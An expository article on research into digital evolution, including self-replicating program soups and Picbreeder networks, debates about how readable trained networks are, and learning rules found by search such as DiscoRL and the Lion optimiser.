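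Lenski and colleagues anticipated the complaint that they had "stacked the deck" by rewarding useful intermediate steps, and replied that evolutionary theory requires such steps. That is a fair answer about how complex functions can evolve. But people chose these rewards and made them larger for harder steps, so the experiment gives no evidence of how often a search finds such a convenient series of steps when nobody has arranged it.

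### A soup of random code

In Avida, people also wrote the first organism. In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) instead started with a "soup" of 131,072 programs, each made of 64 random bytes, and gave them no task or score.

The programs run in BFF, a variant of the minimal programming language Brainfuck. Ten of the 256 possible byte values are instructions, which move two pointers along the program, increase or decrease a byte by one, copy a byte from one pointer to the other, or repeat a loop. The other values do nothing. In each round, or epoch, the simulation joins programs in random pairs, runs each pair as a single 128-byte program, and then splits the pair. Because the code and the data are the same bytes, a program can rewrite itself and its partner while it runs.

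In 40 per cent of 1,000 runs, programs that copied themselves took over the soup within 16,000 epochs. Finding them automatically was difficult, since a replicator may copy only part of its 64 bytes or put the copy in a different position. The team therefore looked for the effect of copying on the whole soup, using a measure they call high-order entropy:

high-order entropy = H − K/n

- H is the Shannon entropy of single bytes, which measures how hard it is to guess a byte from how common each value is.
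- K is the length in bits of the shortest program that could produce the whole soup. Nobody can compute this exactly, so the team used the size of the soup after compression.
- n is the number of bytes in the soup.

A long random string of a's and b's has H = 1 and can't be compressed, so K/n is about 1 and the score is about 0. A string of only a's also scores about 0, because H and K/n are both close to zero. The string "abababab..." scores close to 1, because a and b are equally common but the repetition makes it very easy to compress. A soup full of copies of one varied program scores high for the same reason.

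### Tracing every byte

A high score shows that the soup is repetitive, but not what is causing the repetition. The team therefore gave every byte a unique tag recording when and where it entered the soup. When a program copied a byte, the tag was copied too. Biologists similarly follow a chemical through a body by making it slightly radioactive.

A soup starts with about 8.4 million tags. Without a takeover, the number of different tags falls slowly and levels off at around 3 million. In the run the team studied in detail, the number dropped suddenly and a few tags came to dominate, at the same time as high-order entropy jumped. The team traced these tags back to the tape on which the first replicator formed, at about epoch 2,354. That replicator couldn't tolerate zeros, and a different family of replicators eventually took over.

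The team also ran a replicator one instruction at a time. It ran a loop that copied one of its instructions into the neighbouring program on each pass. It copied itself backwards, but the copy still matched the original because the code was a palindrome.

The best evidence that copying causes the takeover is an experiment in which the team put one working replicator into each of 1,000 random soups. Replicators took over 22 per cent of the soups within 128 epochs, compared with only 3 of 1,000 runs of the same length without the added replicator. A lone replicator often fails because the program it is paired with can destroy it before it spreads.

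### Where the first replicator comes from

The Google group behind the experiment has partly changed its view of what produces the first replicator. In 2024, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argued that replicators arise mostly because programs modify themselves and one another. The 128-epoch runs showed that few soups contained a successful replicator at the start. When the team turned off random mutation and fixed the pattern of pairings, about half of the runs still ended in a takeover.

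In Antikythera's *Origins*, a chapter of his book *What Is Intelligence?*, Agüera y Arcas drew lines from each byte back to its source. The lines showed short, imperfect replicators copying over one another and combining until one could copy a whole tape. He concluded that such mergers matter more than random mutation in producing new things.

Knierim, Versari, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues (2026) tested this in *BFF* with a direct detector of replicators. The detector places a program beside random bytes, runs the pair, moves the resulting copy to the front, and supplies fresh random bytes. It does this five times in a row, in several parallel trials. A program counts as a replicator if at least 48 of its 64 bytes survive reliably. The detector can therefore find replicators that die out before they spread.

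The interacting soup produced its first replicator after about 5 million programs on average. Knierim and colleagues compared this with two methods in which programs never interact. One draws new random programs each time, and the other keeps the same programs and changes a small share of their bytes in each round. The table gives the average number of programs tested before each method found a replicator:

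| How often each byte value occurs | New random programs | 1% of bytes changed per round |
|---|---|---|
| All values equally often | 29 million | 440 million |
| As often as the soup writes them | 1.7 million | 19 million |
| Instructions half of the time | 450,000 | 4.1 million |
| Instructions or the value 64 half of the time | 94,000 | 990,000 |

The value 64 helps because it can start the two pointers exactly one program's length apart. With suitable byte frequencies, mutation alone finds replicators faster than interaction does. But at a rate of change similar to the soup's, mutation was faster only when people chose the frequencies, knowing which bytes were instructions. With the frequencies that the soup produced, it was slower. The soup produced replicators without frequencies chosen by people, but Knierim and colleagues are right that their results give little reason to think interaction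 is an unusually powerful way to search.

To test whether replicators have to form by merging, they also cancelled any interaction that joined copied fragments beyond a set limit of complexity. Replicators still appeared, somewhat later under the tightest of the ordinary limits, but they could no longer take over the soup. The limit probably blocks their spread because a new replicator's first copy of itself also joins bytes that have never been copied together. The traces in *Origins* may well be an accurate history of how replicators formed in those runs, but the blocking experiment shows that they didn't have to form that way.

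Replicators don't arise in every language. When Agüera y Arcas and colleagues used SUBLEQ, a language with only one instruction, none appeared even after billions of executions, though hand-written ones spread readily. The shortest they could write was 60 bytes. None appeared in a variant that allowed a 25-byte replicator either. In a version of the language Forth where a single byte can copy itself, replicators took over in nearly every run within 1,000 epochs. The team suspects that the length of the shortest replicator matters a great deal, but does not think it is the only factor.

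### Origin and present function

*Tapes Together Strong* (2026) studies cooperation among initially random programs that draw on one energy budget for running, interacting and copying. In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) started with random 32-byte programs for the Z80, a 1970s processor. Programs that calculated polynomials correctly got more chances to interact, but still had to evolve their own way of copying themselves.

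The first replicators filled all 32 bytes with copying instructions. As they spread, the number of solved tasks fell, because they overwrote programs that could calculate. Replicators built around LDIR, a Z80 instruction that copies a whole block of memory, later replaced them. These needed only a few bytes for copying, which left room for calculation. That room sped up their spread but was not the only reason for it. LDIR replicators also took over, more slowly, when the team removed the influence of the tasks, and they survived mutations better than their predecessors.

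The experimenters used a storage location called register D to supply the number for the calculation, and set it to zero when programs interacted. In a minority of runs, some programs evolved to check D and stop early if it wasn't zero, which saved running time during the test. Someone who knew only that D supplied an input would not know about this second use.

Cicala and colleagues also warn that their record of descent can mislead. They divided the population into 32 groups, each assigned a different polynomial to calculate, and let programs occasionally interact across groups. Each program's label showed the last group with a solved task from which its lineage had received material. But the code that solves the new task may have evolved before or after the lineage's contact with that group. The team calls these cases "spurious ancestors".

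They tested whether the genealogy was still informative by giving a whole population one task after another. The population did markedly better on the harder polynomials when the tasks followed a common path in the genealogy than when they went from easy to difficult. The path was therefore a useful guide to which tasks help with which others, even though it doesn't show where each piece of code came from.

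### Incomplete records and repeated runs

Perfect tracking of ancestry is not usually possible in living systems, and in very large digital ones it becomes inefficient or unworkable, according to *Ecology, Spatial Structure, and Selection Pressure Induce Strong Signatures in Phylogenetic Structure* (2024). *Trust, but Verify* (2026) describes evolution on wafer-scale chips, where programs move around so much that the researchers estimate ancestry afterwards instead of recording it as it happens.

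*Analysis of Phylogeny Tracking Algorithms for Serial and Multiprocess Applications* (Moreno, Rodriguez Papa and Dolson, 2024) describes two ways to track descent without keeping every record. One is to delete the records of lineages that have died out, which saves memory but also discards evidence of how often promising mutations led nowhere. The other is to attach inherited marks to each genome and work out the family tree from them later. The paper suggests that similar tracing could work for other digitally copied things, such as media files. Texts that AI agents write and pass on are an obvious candidate.

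Starting the record late can lose as much information as recording too little. In *Origins*, Agüera y Arcas calls the first true replicator an "event horizon" because its copies overwrite nearly everything that came before. Someone who examined a BFF soup after replicators had taken over would find many of them but almost no trace of how the first one formed.

Even a complete record covers only one run. In the 23 Avida populations that evolved EQU, the function took between 51 and 721 steps to appear. No simpler function was present in all the parents whose offspring first computed EQU. The harmful mutation at step 110 is the most memorable event in its lineage, but in 20 of the 23 populations EQU did not depend on a harmful mutation in the step just before it appeared.

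*Contingency and determinism in evolution* (Blount, Lenski and Losos, 2018) reviews the long debate among biologists over how far evolution would repeat itself if it could start again. Digital organisms let researchers measure this. In *Influence of chance, history, and adaptation on digital evolution*, Wagenaar and Adami (2004) moved copies of evolved populations into new environments and found that their history still affected their fitness, most of all when the new environment resembled the old one. Ferguson (2024) studied lineages of digital organisms that had evolved the ability to learn. In every lineage, single mutations greatly raised the odds that learning would appear later, in some cases from rare to nearly certain.

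## Picture-drawing networks bred by people and their trained copies

Picbreeder was a website where visitors bred pictures. A small neural network drew each picture, and an evolutionary search produced the networks, guided by visitors' choices instead of a fitness score. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), Kumar, Clune and colleagues compared three of these networks with gradient-trained networks that drew the same pictures, and found the evolved ones far easier to understand. In 2019, Clune had expected that systems with less human design would be harder to understand.

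### How visitors bred the pictures

Each network draws its picture one point at a time. It receives a constant and the point's horizontal position x, vertical position y and distance from the centre, and outputs the point's hue, saturation and brightness.

The neurons apply different mathematical functions, which the search also chooses. One is the Gaussian, g(x) = 2e^(−x²) − 1. It gives the same value, about 0.56, at x = 0.5 and x = −0.5, so a neuron that applies it to x has the same activity on the left and right of the picture. Later neurons that use this output can have the same symmetry. The sine function produces repeating stripes.

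A visitor saw 15 pictures and picked one or more as parents. If the visitor picked several, the software combined the networks that drew them. It then mutated the network by changing connection strengths or adding neurons and connections. Networks started small and grew over the generations. Visitors could publish a picture for others to continue from, and they didn't need a goal. Someone breeding pictures of eggs could switch to teapots if a picture began to look like one. Most possible networks of this kind draw shapeless blobs, but visitors found thousands of interesting pictures.

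These networks are convenient to study because each inner neuron also produces one number for each point. An investigator can colour the points by that number and see everything the neuron does across the picture.

### The trained copies

Kumar and colleagues used evolved networks that draw a skull, a butterfly and an apple. They first tried training a network with the skull network's wiring, starting from random connection strengths, but all three attempts got stuck. Evolved wiring is sparse and irregular, and some connections skip several layers. So they converted each evolved network into a standard layered one, in which every neuron can connect to every neuron in the next layer. Where a connection had skipped layers, they added neurons that pass a value along unchanged. The converted network performs the same computation as the original.

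To make the copy, the researchers gave this layered layout new random connection strengths and trained it for 100,000 steps to match the colours of the evolved picture. The copies looked practically identical to the originals. Training could in principle have reached the evolved solution, since the converted network has the same layout and differs only in its connection strengths.

The trained copy ended up with a very different internal structure from the evolved skull network. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists. Different neurons correspond to the skull's overall shape, eyes, nose and mouth, and the network contains only 24 distinct inner pictures. The trained copy's inner pictures are mostly irregular, finely detailed patterns that look little like a skull, and symmetry doesn't appear until the output.

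The other two pairs differ in similar ways. The evolved butterfly is symmetrical from early on, while its copy builds the two wings separately. The evolved apple network handles the stem and body separately before combining them, but its copy mixes stem, body and background throughout.

The team then varied one connection strength at a time and redrew the picture. In the evolved skull, one connection controlled the height of the mouth and another made the skull wink. In the evolved apple, one swung the stem around. Varying connections in the trained skull produced meaningless distortions, and in the trained butterfly it often broke the symmetry. Some connections in the trained apple controlled its size but also changed the stem. The paper shows examples selected to present both kinds of network at their best, and the team published the full set.

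A toy example shows how networks that draw identical pictures can respond differently to a change in one weight. Suppose one network sets brightness to w × g(x), with w = 1. Another draws the same picture with two neurons, one computing g(x) only on the left half and the other only on the right, and multiplies their outputs by a and b, both equal to 1. Raising w to 1.2 changes the brightness at both x = −0.5 and x = 0.5 from 0.56 to 0.67. Raising a to 1.2 changes only the left side, because nothing in the second network links a to b.

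### The fractured entangled representation hypothesis

Kumar and colleagues call the second kind of organisation fractured, meaning that a network splits the information behind a single concept into disconnected pieces and uses different pieces in different contexts. It is also entangled if things that should be independent affect one another, for example if changing one feature of a picture also alters the background colour. The ideal opposite is a unified factored representation, in which the network has one mechanism for each concept (unified) and keeps independent concepts apart (factored). "Representation" here covers everything about how a network organises what it has learned, including information already present in its inputs.

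They hypothesise that training a network towards a specific objective tends to produce fractured entangled representations. They expect an evolutionary search with a fixed target to have the same problem, so they don't blame gradient descent alone.

They care about this because it may affect how well a network generalizes and keeps learning. Where training examples are scarce, a network has to apply principles learned elsewhere, and a principle that exists only as several local rules may not extend to the new case. Continued learning also proceeds by small changes to connection strengths, and if most such changes break regularities, the network has to keep repairing what it already had. If it has separate mechanisms for arithmetic in calculus and in physics, improving one won't improve the other.

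Testing the network's output can't reveal the difference, since the trained network draws the skull correctly at essentially every point. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes the hypothesis that two networks can be equivalent under observation alone but respond differently to an intervention.

Kumar and colleagues' evidence about large models comes partly from odd failures. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three trials, but got the same sum wrong every time when the objects were chickens, ducks and geese. An image generator from 2025 could draw a man's hand with an extra thumb, but not an ape's. GPT-4 no longer made the counting mistake, and Kumar and colleagues say it may have unified its methods of counting or may just have learned enough separate cases to cover the gap. This is reasonable, but it means that successes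 hardly count against the hypothesis even though failures count as support, so only evidence from inside the models can settle the matter.

Researchers found that a network trained on moves in the board game Othello tracked the board with many narrow rules, each tied to particular squares. Anthropic's model Claude added 36 and 59 partly by using a rule for adding a number "around 40" to one "around 50". Both findings fit the idea of fracture, but people also estimate sums while calculating them, and we wouldn't conclude from this that they lack a general method of addition.

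### Other explanations for the difference

The direct comparison with trained copies covers only three pictures, which are among the most notable on Picbreeder. Their networks are probably not unusual, though. Kumar and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Huizinga, Stanley and Clune, which found that Picbreeder networks commonly allow separate control of features that people would want to vary.

Human taste influenced both the networks and how people judged them. Visitors tend to like symmetry and recognise faces. In the skull's ancestry, symmetry appeared between steps 20 and 36, and a face with eyes and a mouth appeared before anything that looked like a skull. People then judged the finished networks by looking for symmetry, eyes and mouths. An evolved network whose parts matched nothing a person recognises would probably have done worse on this test, even if it was just as well organised.

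The search may also have favoured the property that the single-connection test measures. Visitors always chose among mutated offspring, so a network whose mutants produced incoherent pictures would have offered them little worth choosing. Training never rewarded the copies for producing coherent pictures when their connections changed. The evolved networks' advantage would still be real, but it would come from selection among mutants, and training could include a similar pressure.

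The layouts differed too. The converted network and its copy have the same neurons, but most of the possible connections in the converted network are zero because the original was sparsely wired, while training could use all of them in the copy. The evolved networks also grew gradually, with no fixed target, which Kumar and colleagues think may matter more than the evolutionary algorithm. They cite 2011 experiments by Woolley and Stanley that used the same kind of search with Picbreeder pictures as explicit targets. The resulting networks had significantly more neurons and connections than the originals. Size is only an indirect sign of fracture, but this result suggests that evolution without the visitors would not have produced such tidy networks.

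Finally, Kumar and colleagues judged the networks by eye, without a score like the smearedness that Hintze and colleagues calculated for evolved agents. They did check whether the trained networks' concepts might be organised in combinations of neurons instead of single ones. Redrawing the trained skull network's activity in terms of its main combinations made it look only slightly more organised, and varying random combinations of connections still distorted the picture. They also retrained the copies with the ReLU function, which outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged. The inner pictures then contained skull shapes, but with erratic fine patterns on top.

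### Measuring the effect and changing it

Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) replaced the human judge with a vision-language model, which can answer questions about pictures, in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*. They slightly changed each non-zero connection in turn and asked the model whether the resulting picture still showed, say, a skull. A network's score is the share of its connections that pass this test.

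They found that the layout explains part of the difference. When they kept the evolved wiring pattern, randomised the other connection strengths and retrained, some inner pictures came out symmetrical. They also trained dense networks, repeatedly removed neurons that nearly duplicated others in the same layer, and retrained the rest. One network shrank from 5,477 connections to 343 and became visibly more orderly. Networks cut to the same size by three standard pruning methods scored zero on all three pictures, so having few connections was not enough. The best number of layers differed from picture to picture, and the score dropped quickly with more or fewer.

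The score measures how robust the picture is more directly than it measures whether the network keeps concepts apart. A connection that has no effect passes the test, and so does one that changes the eyes and mouth together, as long as the result still looks like a skull.

Kumar and colleagues had wondered whether a network that had to draw many skulls would be forced to discover symmetry. Do and colleagues trained one network to draw three different pictures and found that this destroyed the orderly structure, but those pictures had much less in common than three skulls would.

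*In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) reran Picbreeder with vision-language models making the choices instead of human visitors. The resulting skull network was much less fractured than the gradient-trained one, but its parts did not correspond neatly to features such as an opening mouth. Some of the order therefore seems possible without human visitors, though this is one skull, and the vision-language models were trained on human pictures and text.

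Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, changed the training instead. Lehman and Stanley worked on this paper too. A second network, the "unified factored organizer", tries to compress the inner pictures of the first and then reconstruct them. In one version, it has to squeeze each neuron's picture, with more than 65,000 points, into just two numbers. The first network then learns to minimise:

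total loss = task loss + λ × reconstruction error

The task loss measures how far the drawn picture is from the target, and λ sets the strength of the added penalty. λ starts at zero so that the network can begin to learn the task. Irregular patterns are hard for the organizer to reconstruct, so the penalty pushes the network towards regular ones. The organizer updates only on the parts it already reconstructs best, because otherwise it might learn to reconstruct the irregular ones too.

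A butterfly network trained with this penalty developed more regular inner pictures, as expected, since the penalty rewards regularity. A better test trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, on division modulo 97, arithmetic that uses only the whole numbers from 0 to 96. Such networks often memorise their training examples long before they can solve new ones. In one ordinary run, the transformer learned its examples within 1,000 steps but took about 79,000 to generalise. The best version of the penalty cut the median time to generalise by a factor of about 12, compared with a standard penalty on large connection strengths alone.

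This is the best evidence so far that more regular internal patterns help a network generalise. However, the task suits the method, because a network that has learned modular arithmetic has very regular patterns. Modular arithmetic follows a few exact rules, while language has many more exceptions.

### Readable neurons in language models

Other researchers reported finding less disorder in trained networks than they had expected. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that it was largely a misreading to think, as many had, that language models pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons when they run out of room, an idea known as superposition. Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activity separately and calls each a pole. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90 per cent of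 poles had one main job, about 7 per cent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent were not yet understood.

Cammarata thinks many neurons that seem to have unrelated jobs expanded from a single job. For example, a neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". According to the essay itself, the percentages depend on how much weak activity an investigator counts and on what counts as one job. *Media Monitor* (2026) relays two doubts reported in *MIT Technology Review*. Chris Potts of Stanford considered the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of top models' inner workings.

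Two other papers support the essay. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, had already found that neurons describe a model's computations as sparsely as the artificial features that researchers train separate networks to extract. In a technical companion to the essay, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had a judge model read short descriptions of neurons and predict whether each neuron would fire in a passage. It was right 95 per cent of the time when the alternative was random text. They also silenced the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations in one model at each step, which increased its prediction error by only 2.9 per cent. They accept that some neurons do have unrelated roles.

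The last result may be less encouraging for larger models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), published under the name inneratom-ai, applied the same limit on error to 23 models. In the Gemma 3 family, the smallest model needed 37.9 per cent of its neurons for each word or word fragment. The largest needed only 21.5 per cent, but that was about twenty times as many neurons. Even if every neuron is readable, an explanation of a single prediction may involve too many of them for a person to follow.

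*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) examines what neurons contribute to a model's output, as well as what makes them fire. One neuron adds the name "John" for unrelated inputs, both when the answer is John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is John the Gospel writer. In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less.

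### Readable is not the same as unified

A neuron is readable if a short description covers what it does. A concept is unified if the network has a single mechanism for it. A network could have one neuron that counts stationery and another that counts animals. Each neuron would be readable, but counting would not be unified. Cammarata would call that network clean, while Kumar and colleagues would call it fractured. The toy network with separate left and right neurons also has readable neurons but lacks a unified concept.

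Shone and Dunlap may have found a real example. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, because the model recalled the fact through several paths. The neurons on those paths generally represented related concepts, so the paths were readable. Whether the paths are also fractured depends on whether they duplicate one another or contribute different clues to the same answer.

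The two sides come closer on entanglement. Kumar and colleagues suggested that when a single neuron has several unrelated functions, fractured, entangled circuitry is probably the cause. If such neurons are rare in language models, that argument is much weaker. But their main test instead measures what else changes when somebody alters a connection, and a neuron with one clear function can still have side effects later in the network.

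Some of the neuron research involves interventions. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap steered models' behaviour using the outputs of selected neurons, about as well as with methods that need training. They also found that further training reuses functions that neurons had already acquired. This is some evidence against the expectation that trained networks are poor foundations for later learning, but a network can reuse parts and still have several versions of the same part.

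Sheppard and colleagues reply to Cammarata that even if networks are easier to understand than people thought, interpretability research mostly describes representations without evaluating them. That distinction is fair, but their evidence also has a gap, because the pictures that clearly show fracture come from tiny networks that each learned one image. The disorder in those networks' neurons has turned out to be a poor guide to how neurons look in large language models. To test for fracture in language models, someone could identify the neurons a model uses to count pencils, change only those to improve its pencil counting, and check whether it also gets better at counting chickens.

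## A learning rule discovered by search

Most AI agents learn by a rule that a person wrote. Researchers can also search for a rule instead of writing it, an approach called meta-learning, or learning to learn. In 2025 Google DeepMind published a rule found this way, which trained agents to play Atari video games better than any published rule that people had designed. The rule is a neural network with no equations to read, and its creators could explain only part of what it does.

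### Two loops

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment and receives rewards, such as points in a game. Its policy gives the probability of each action in each situation. In the inner loop, a learning rule uses the agent's experience to change its connection strengths so that it earns more reward. The outer loop trains agents under the current rule, measures how much reward they earn, and adjusts the rule so that agents will earn more.

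Most learning rules also make the agent learn to predict. The most common prediction is a value, the total reward the agent can expect from now on. Many rules train values by bootstrapping, or using a later prediction to correct an earlier one. Suppose an agent predicts a value of 5, takes a step that earns nothing, and then predicts a value of 10. If the rule discounts future reward by 10 per cent per step, the target for the earlier prediction is 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, so the rule moves that prediction from 5 towards 9.

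Human designers normally decide both what an agent predicts and how its learning rule uses those predictions. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020) left both decisions to the outer loop. Its agents output a list of numbers with no assigned meaning, and the outer loop determined what the numbers predicted. The resulting rule had its own alternative to value functions and form of bootstrapping. Although it was discovered on toy tasks, it could compete with human-designed rules on a much harder benchmark.

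### What the 2025 rule takes in and puts out

Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) developed this idea on a much larger scale in *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*. They call their rule DiscoRL. According to *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), one reader's summary of the article, each agent has five outputs:

- π, its policy
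- y, a prediction based on the current observation, with no assigned meaning
- z, a prediction for each possible action, also with no assigned meaning
- q, the value of each action
- p, an extra prediction about the policy

The rule is a separate network, the meta-network. It receives a short stretch of an agent's experience, consisting of the agent's outputs at each step, the rewards, and whether the episode ended. It processes the steps in reverse order, so later events can affect the targets for earlier steps. It then puts out targets for the policy and the two unnamed predictions, written π̂, ŷ and ẑ. The agent's connection strengths change so as to reduce this loss, averaged over its experience:

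L = D(π̂, π) + D(ŷ, y) + D(ẑ, z) + L_aux

Here D measures how far an output is from its target, and L_aux is a similar term for q and p, which people designed. For example, if an agent moves left with probability 0.5 and the rule sets a target of 0.7, the agent becomes more likely to move left. *GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026) therefore calls the rule a "teacher".

### How the team found the rule

The meta-network starts with random weights, so its first targets are arbitrary. Oh and colleagues ran a large population of agents, each in its own environment and all using the same meta-network. They then adjusted the meta-network by following the meta-gradient:

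∇_η J ≈ average of (∇_η θ)(∇_θ J)

- η stands for the weights of the rule.
- θ stands for the weights of an agent.
- J is the reward that the agent earns.
- ∇_η θ is how much the agent's weights would change, after some learning, if the rule's weights changed slightly.
- ∇_θ J is how much the reward would change if the agent's weights changed slightly.

Suppose η and θ are each a single weight. If raising η by 0.01 makes the agent learn a θ that is 0.005 higher, and each 0.005 added to θ earns 0.02 more reward, then the meta-gradient is 0.5 × 4 = 2, which is positive, so the outer loop raises η.

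The outer loop that found DiscoRL follows a gradient, and the agents in this population don't compete or reproduce, so the search was not evolutionary. DiscoRL still fits Clune's idea of an AI-generating algorithm, which allows both gradient-based and evolutionary search. As with the evolved systems, no person chose how it works.

The team produced two versions of the rule, Disco57 from 57 Atari games and Disco103 from those games plus two more varied collections of environments, ProcGen and DMLab-30. According to the summary, discovering Disco103 took 206 agents and 60 hours on 2,048 processor cores designed for AI.

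According to the summary, Disco57 beat published methods on ProcGen, which it had never encountered. It also placed third on the leaderboard of a 2021 competition in *NetHack*, a complicated dungeon game, without the hand-made subtasks that designers often add. Disco103 did about as well as Disco57 on Atari and better on every other benchmark in the main comparison. One of these was *Crafter*, a survival game that neither version had trained on, where Disco103 played at human level.

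Gaspard tested Disco103 on a much smaller scale, with small agents that received lists of numbers instead of images and learned for 4 million steps. It beat DQN, a well-known human-designed rule, on two of six tasks and lost on the other four. One of its wins, 441 points to 389 in *Seaquest*, was small compared with the differences between individual agents. These conditions were far from those in which the rule developed, so the result is better evidence of the rule's range than of whether the original scores hold up. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026) found another limit when it tested the rule with several agents learning at once. On a navigation task, Disco103 scored 0.14 for progress over all of training, compared with 0.89 for MAPPO, a human-designed method for groups of agents.

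Gaspard also ran a discovery process from scratch on 16 randomly generated games and kept the untrained rule as a control. Agents that learned from the untrained rule did about as well on the generated games as agents acting at random. The trained rule did better than the untrained one on all 26 games tested, six of which people had designed, but DQN still beat it on most of them.

### What the unnamed predictions track

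Oh and colleagues found that the unnamed predictions carry information about events a moderate time ahead. According to the summary, the predictions often spike before important events such as large rewards. They also contain information about the future entropy of the policy, which measures how evenly the agent will spread its probability over its actions. The predictions depend on different parts of the observation than the policy and values do.

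This is good evidence that the predictions are more than relabeled values. But as with the neurons in evolved agents, it doesn't show that the rule uses the information.

The evidence for bootstrapping is stronger because it comes from an intervention. The researchers perturbed an agent's later predictions and checked whether the rule's targets for earlier steps changed. In the example above, raising the later value from 10 to 11 would raise the earlier target from 9 to 9.9, but if the rule didn't use later predictions, the target would stay at 9. In DiscoRL, later predictions strongly affected earlier targets. Nobody had programmed the rule to bootstrap, but people had made it easy by supplying the agent's predictions as inputs and processing them in reverse.

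The summary's author notes that nobody has a clear account of what each signal represents. Gaspard's agents, built for the released rule, had 600 numbers in one prediction vector alone. "Large rewards" and "future entropy" describe some of what such vectors contain, but these descriptions aren't a rule a person could write down and use instead.

### Experiments on the rule's memory

*Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (Luo, 2026) examined a memory in Disco103 that the original analysis, which covered Disco57, had left unexplained. This memory persists from one update to the next throughout an agent's training. Luo reset it, froze it or replaced it with another agent's while leaving the rest of the system running.

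In one experiment, Luo multiplied every reward in a simple game called *Catch* by the same number. This doesn't change which actions are best, but it can disrupt a learning rule suited to rewards of a certain size. With the memory working, agents got at least 80 per cent of the way from random to perfect play with multipliers from 0.001 to 1,000. When Luo reset the memory to zero after every update, they managed this only with multipliers from 1 to 1,000. The memory therefore helps the rule handle very small rewards, at least in this game. In a simplified version of *Breakout*, agents handled all five multipliers tested even without the memory.

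Luo then gave new agents memories from agents that had trained with rewards of a very different size. On a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is perfect, agents with tiny rewards scored 0.53 if the borrowed memory could change as they learned, but only 0.02 if Luo restored it after every update. With a memory from an agent trained on the same tiny rewards, they scored about 0.9 either way. So the memory holds something specific to the size of the rewards, and the rule can gradually correct it.

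Another of Luo's results shows that an investigator could easily mistake the effect of a smaller store of experience for an ability to adapt to change. When the controls of *Catch* reversed partway through training, agents using Disco103 recovered much better than agents using DQN. Both methods learn partly from stored experience, but DQN's store held 100,000 steps, so it kept learning from the old controls for longer. When Luo gave DQN a store the same size as Disco103's, DQN recovered slightly better than Disco103. When Luo instead emptied DQN's store at the moment of the switch, DQN's lead was larger.

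### Lion, a rule found as code

The outer loop can also search for rules written as ordinary programs. In *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023) used an evolutionary search to find an optimiser, the rule that uses a network's gradients to adjust its weights, or connection strengths. A weight's gradient is the slope of the error with respect to that weight. If the gradient is positive, raising the weight would increase the error, so an optimiser normally lowers the weight.

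The search started with 1,000 copies of AdamW, a widely used human-designed optimiser, each written as a list of mathematical operations. It repeatedly picked two programs at random and copied the one that had trained a small network to perform better. It then inserted, deleted or altered one statement in the copy, and the new program replaced the oldest in the population. Evolution mattered, since a random search of more than two million programs found nothing as good as AdamW.

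By the end of a run, about 70 per cent of statements had no effect on a program's output. The team had allowed such statements because each mutation could change only one statement, and a later mutation might make a useless statement useful. The software removed them automatically by tracing how each output depended on the inputs, without doing the calculations, and deleting every statement that no output depended on.

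This left a program of a dozen statements, which the team simplified by hand. In the table, g is the gradient, w is the weight, and m and v are two stored quantities.

| What the evolved program did | What Chen and colleagues did with it |
|---|---|
| Limited the size of g, then took its arcsine | Removed both steps, because results did not get worse |
| Set m to 0.101g + 0.899v | Kept it, with constants of 0.1 and 0.9 |
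| Set v to −0.109g + 1.109m | Merged it with the line above into one running average |
| Divided m by the square root of m² | Replaced it with the sign of m |
| Added 0.4602w to the update | Kept it, with an adjustable constant |
| Stored the hyperbolic cosine of the update in m | Removed it, because the next step overwrites m |

Some of these changes are exact. Dividing any nonzero number by the square root of its square gives its sign. Others are approximations, such as rounding the constants to 0.9 and 1.1. Substituting the table's second line into its third gives a new v of about 0.003g + 0.997v with the original constants, and 0.01g + 0.99v with the rounded ones. The final optimiser uses the rounded version, so each new gradient counts about three times as much in the stored average as it did in the evolved program. The final rule is similar to the evolved one but not identical, and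 the evidence that it works comes from the team's tests of the simplified version.

They named it Lion. At each training step, it does the following for every weight:

u = sign(β₁m + (1 − β₁)g)

new w = w − η(u + λw)

new m = β₂m + (1 − β₂)g

- m is the momentum, a running average of past gradients.
- β₁ and β₂ set how much the momentum counts compared with the current gradient. Their defaults are 0.9 and 0.99.
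- u is the direction of the step, either +1 or −1 (or 0 if the sum is exactly zero).
- η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. In Lion it is a single number, unrelated to the η of the meta-gradient.
- λ is the strength of weight decay, which pulls every weight towards zero.

Suppose w = 0.5, m = −0.03, g = 0.2, η = 0.01 and λ = 0.1. The sum inside the sign function is 0.9 × (−0.03) + 0.1 × 0.2 = −0.007, so u = −1. The new weight is 0.5 − 0.01 × (−1 + 0.05) = 0.5095, and the new momentum is 0.99 × (−0.03) + 0.01 × 0.2 = −0.0277. The current gradient alone would have lowered the weight, but the momentum term was larger and had the opposite sign. If g had been 0.4, u would have been +1 and the weight would have fallen to 0.4895. A gradient of 4 would have lowered it by the same amount, because Lion uses only the sign of the sum.

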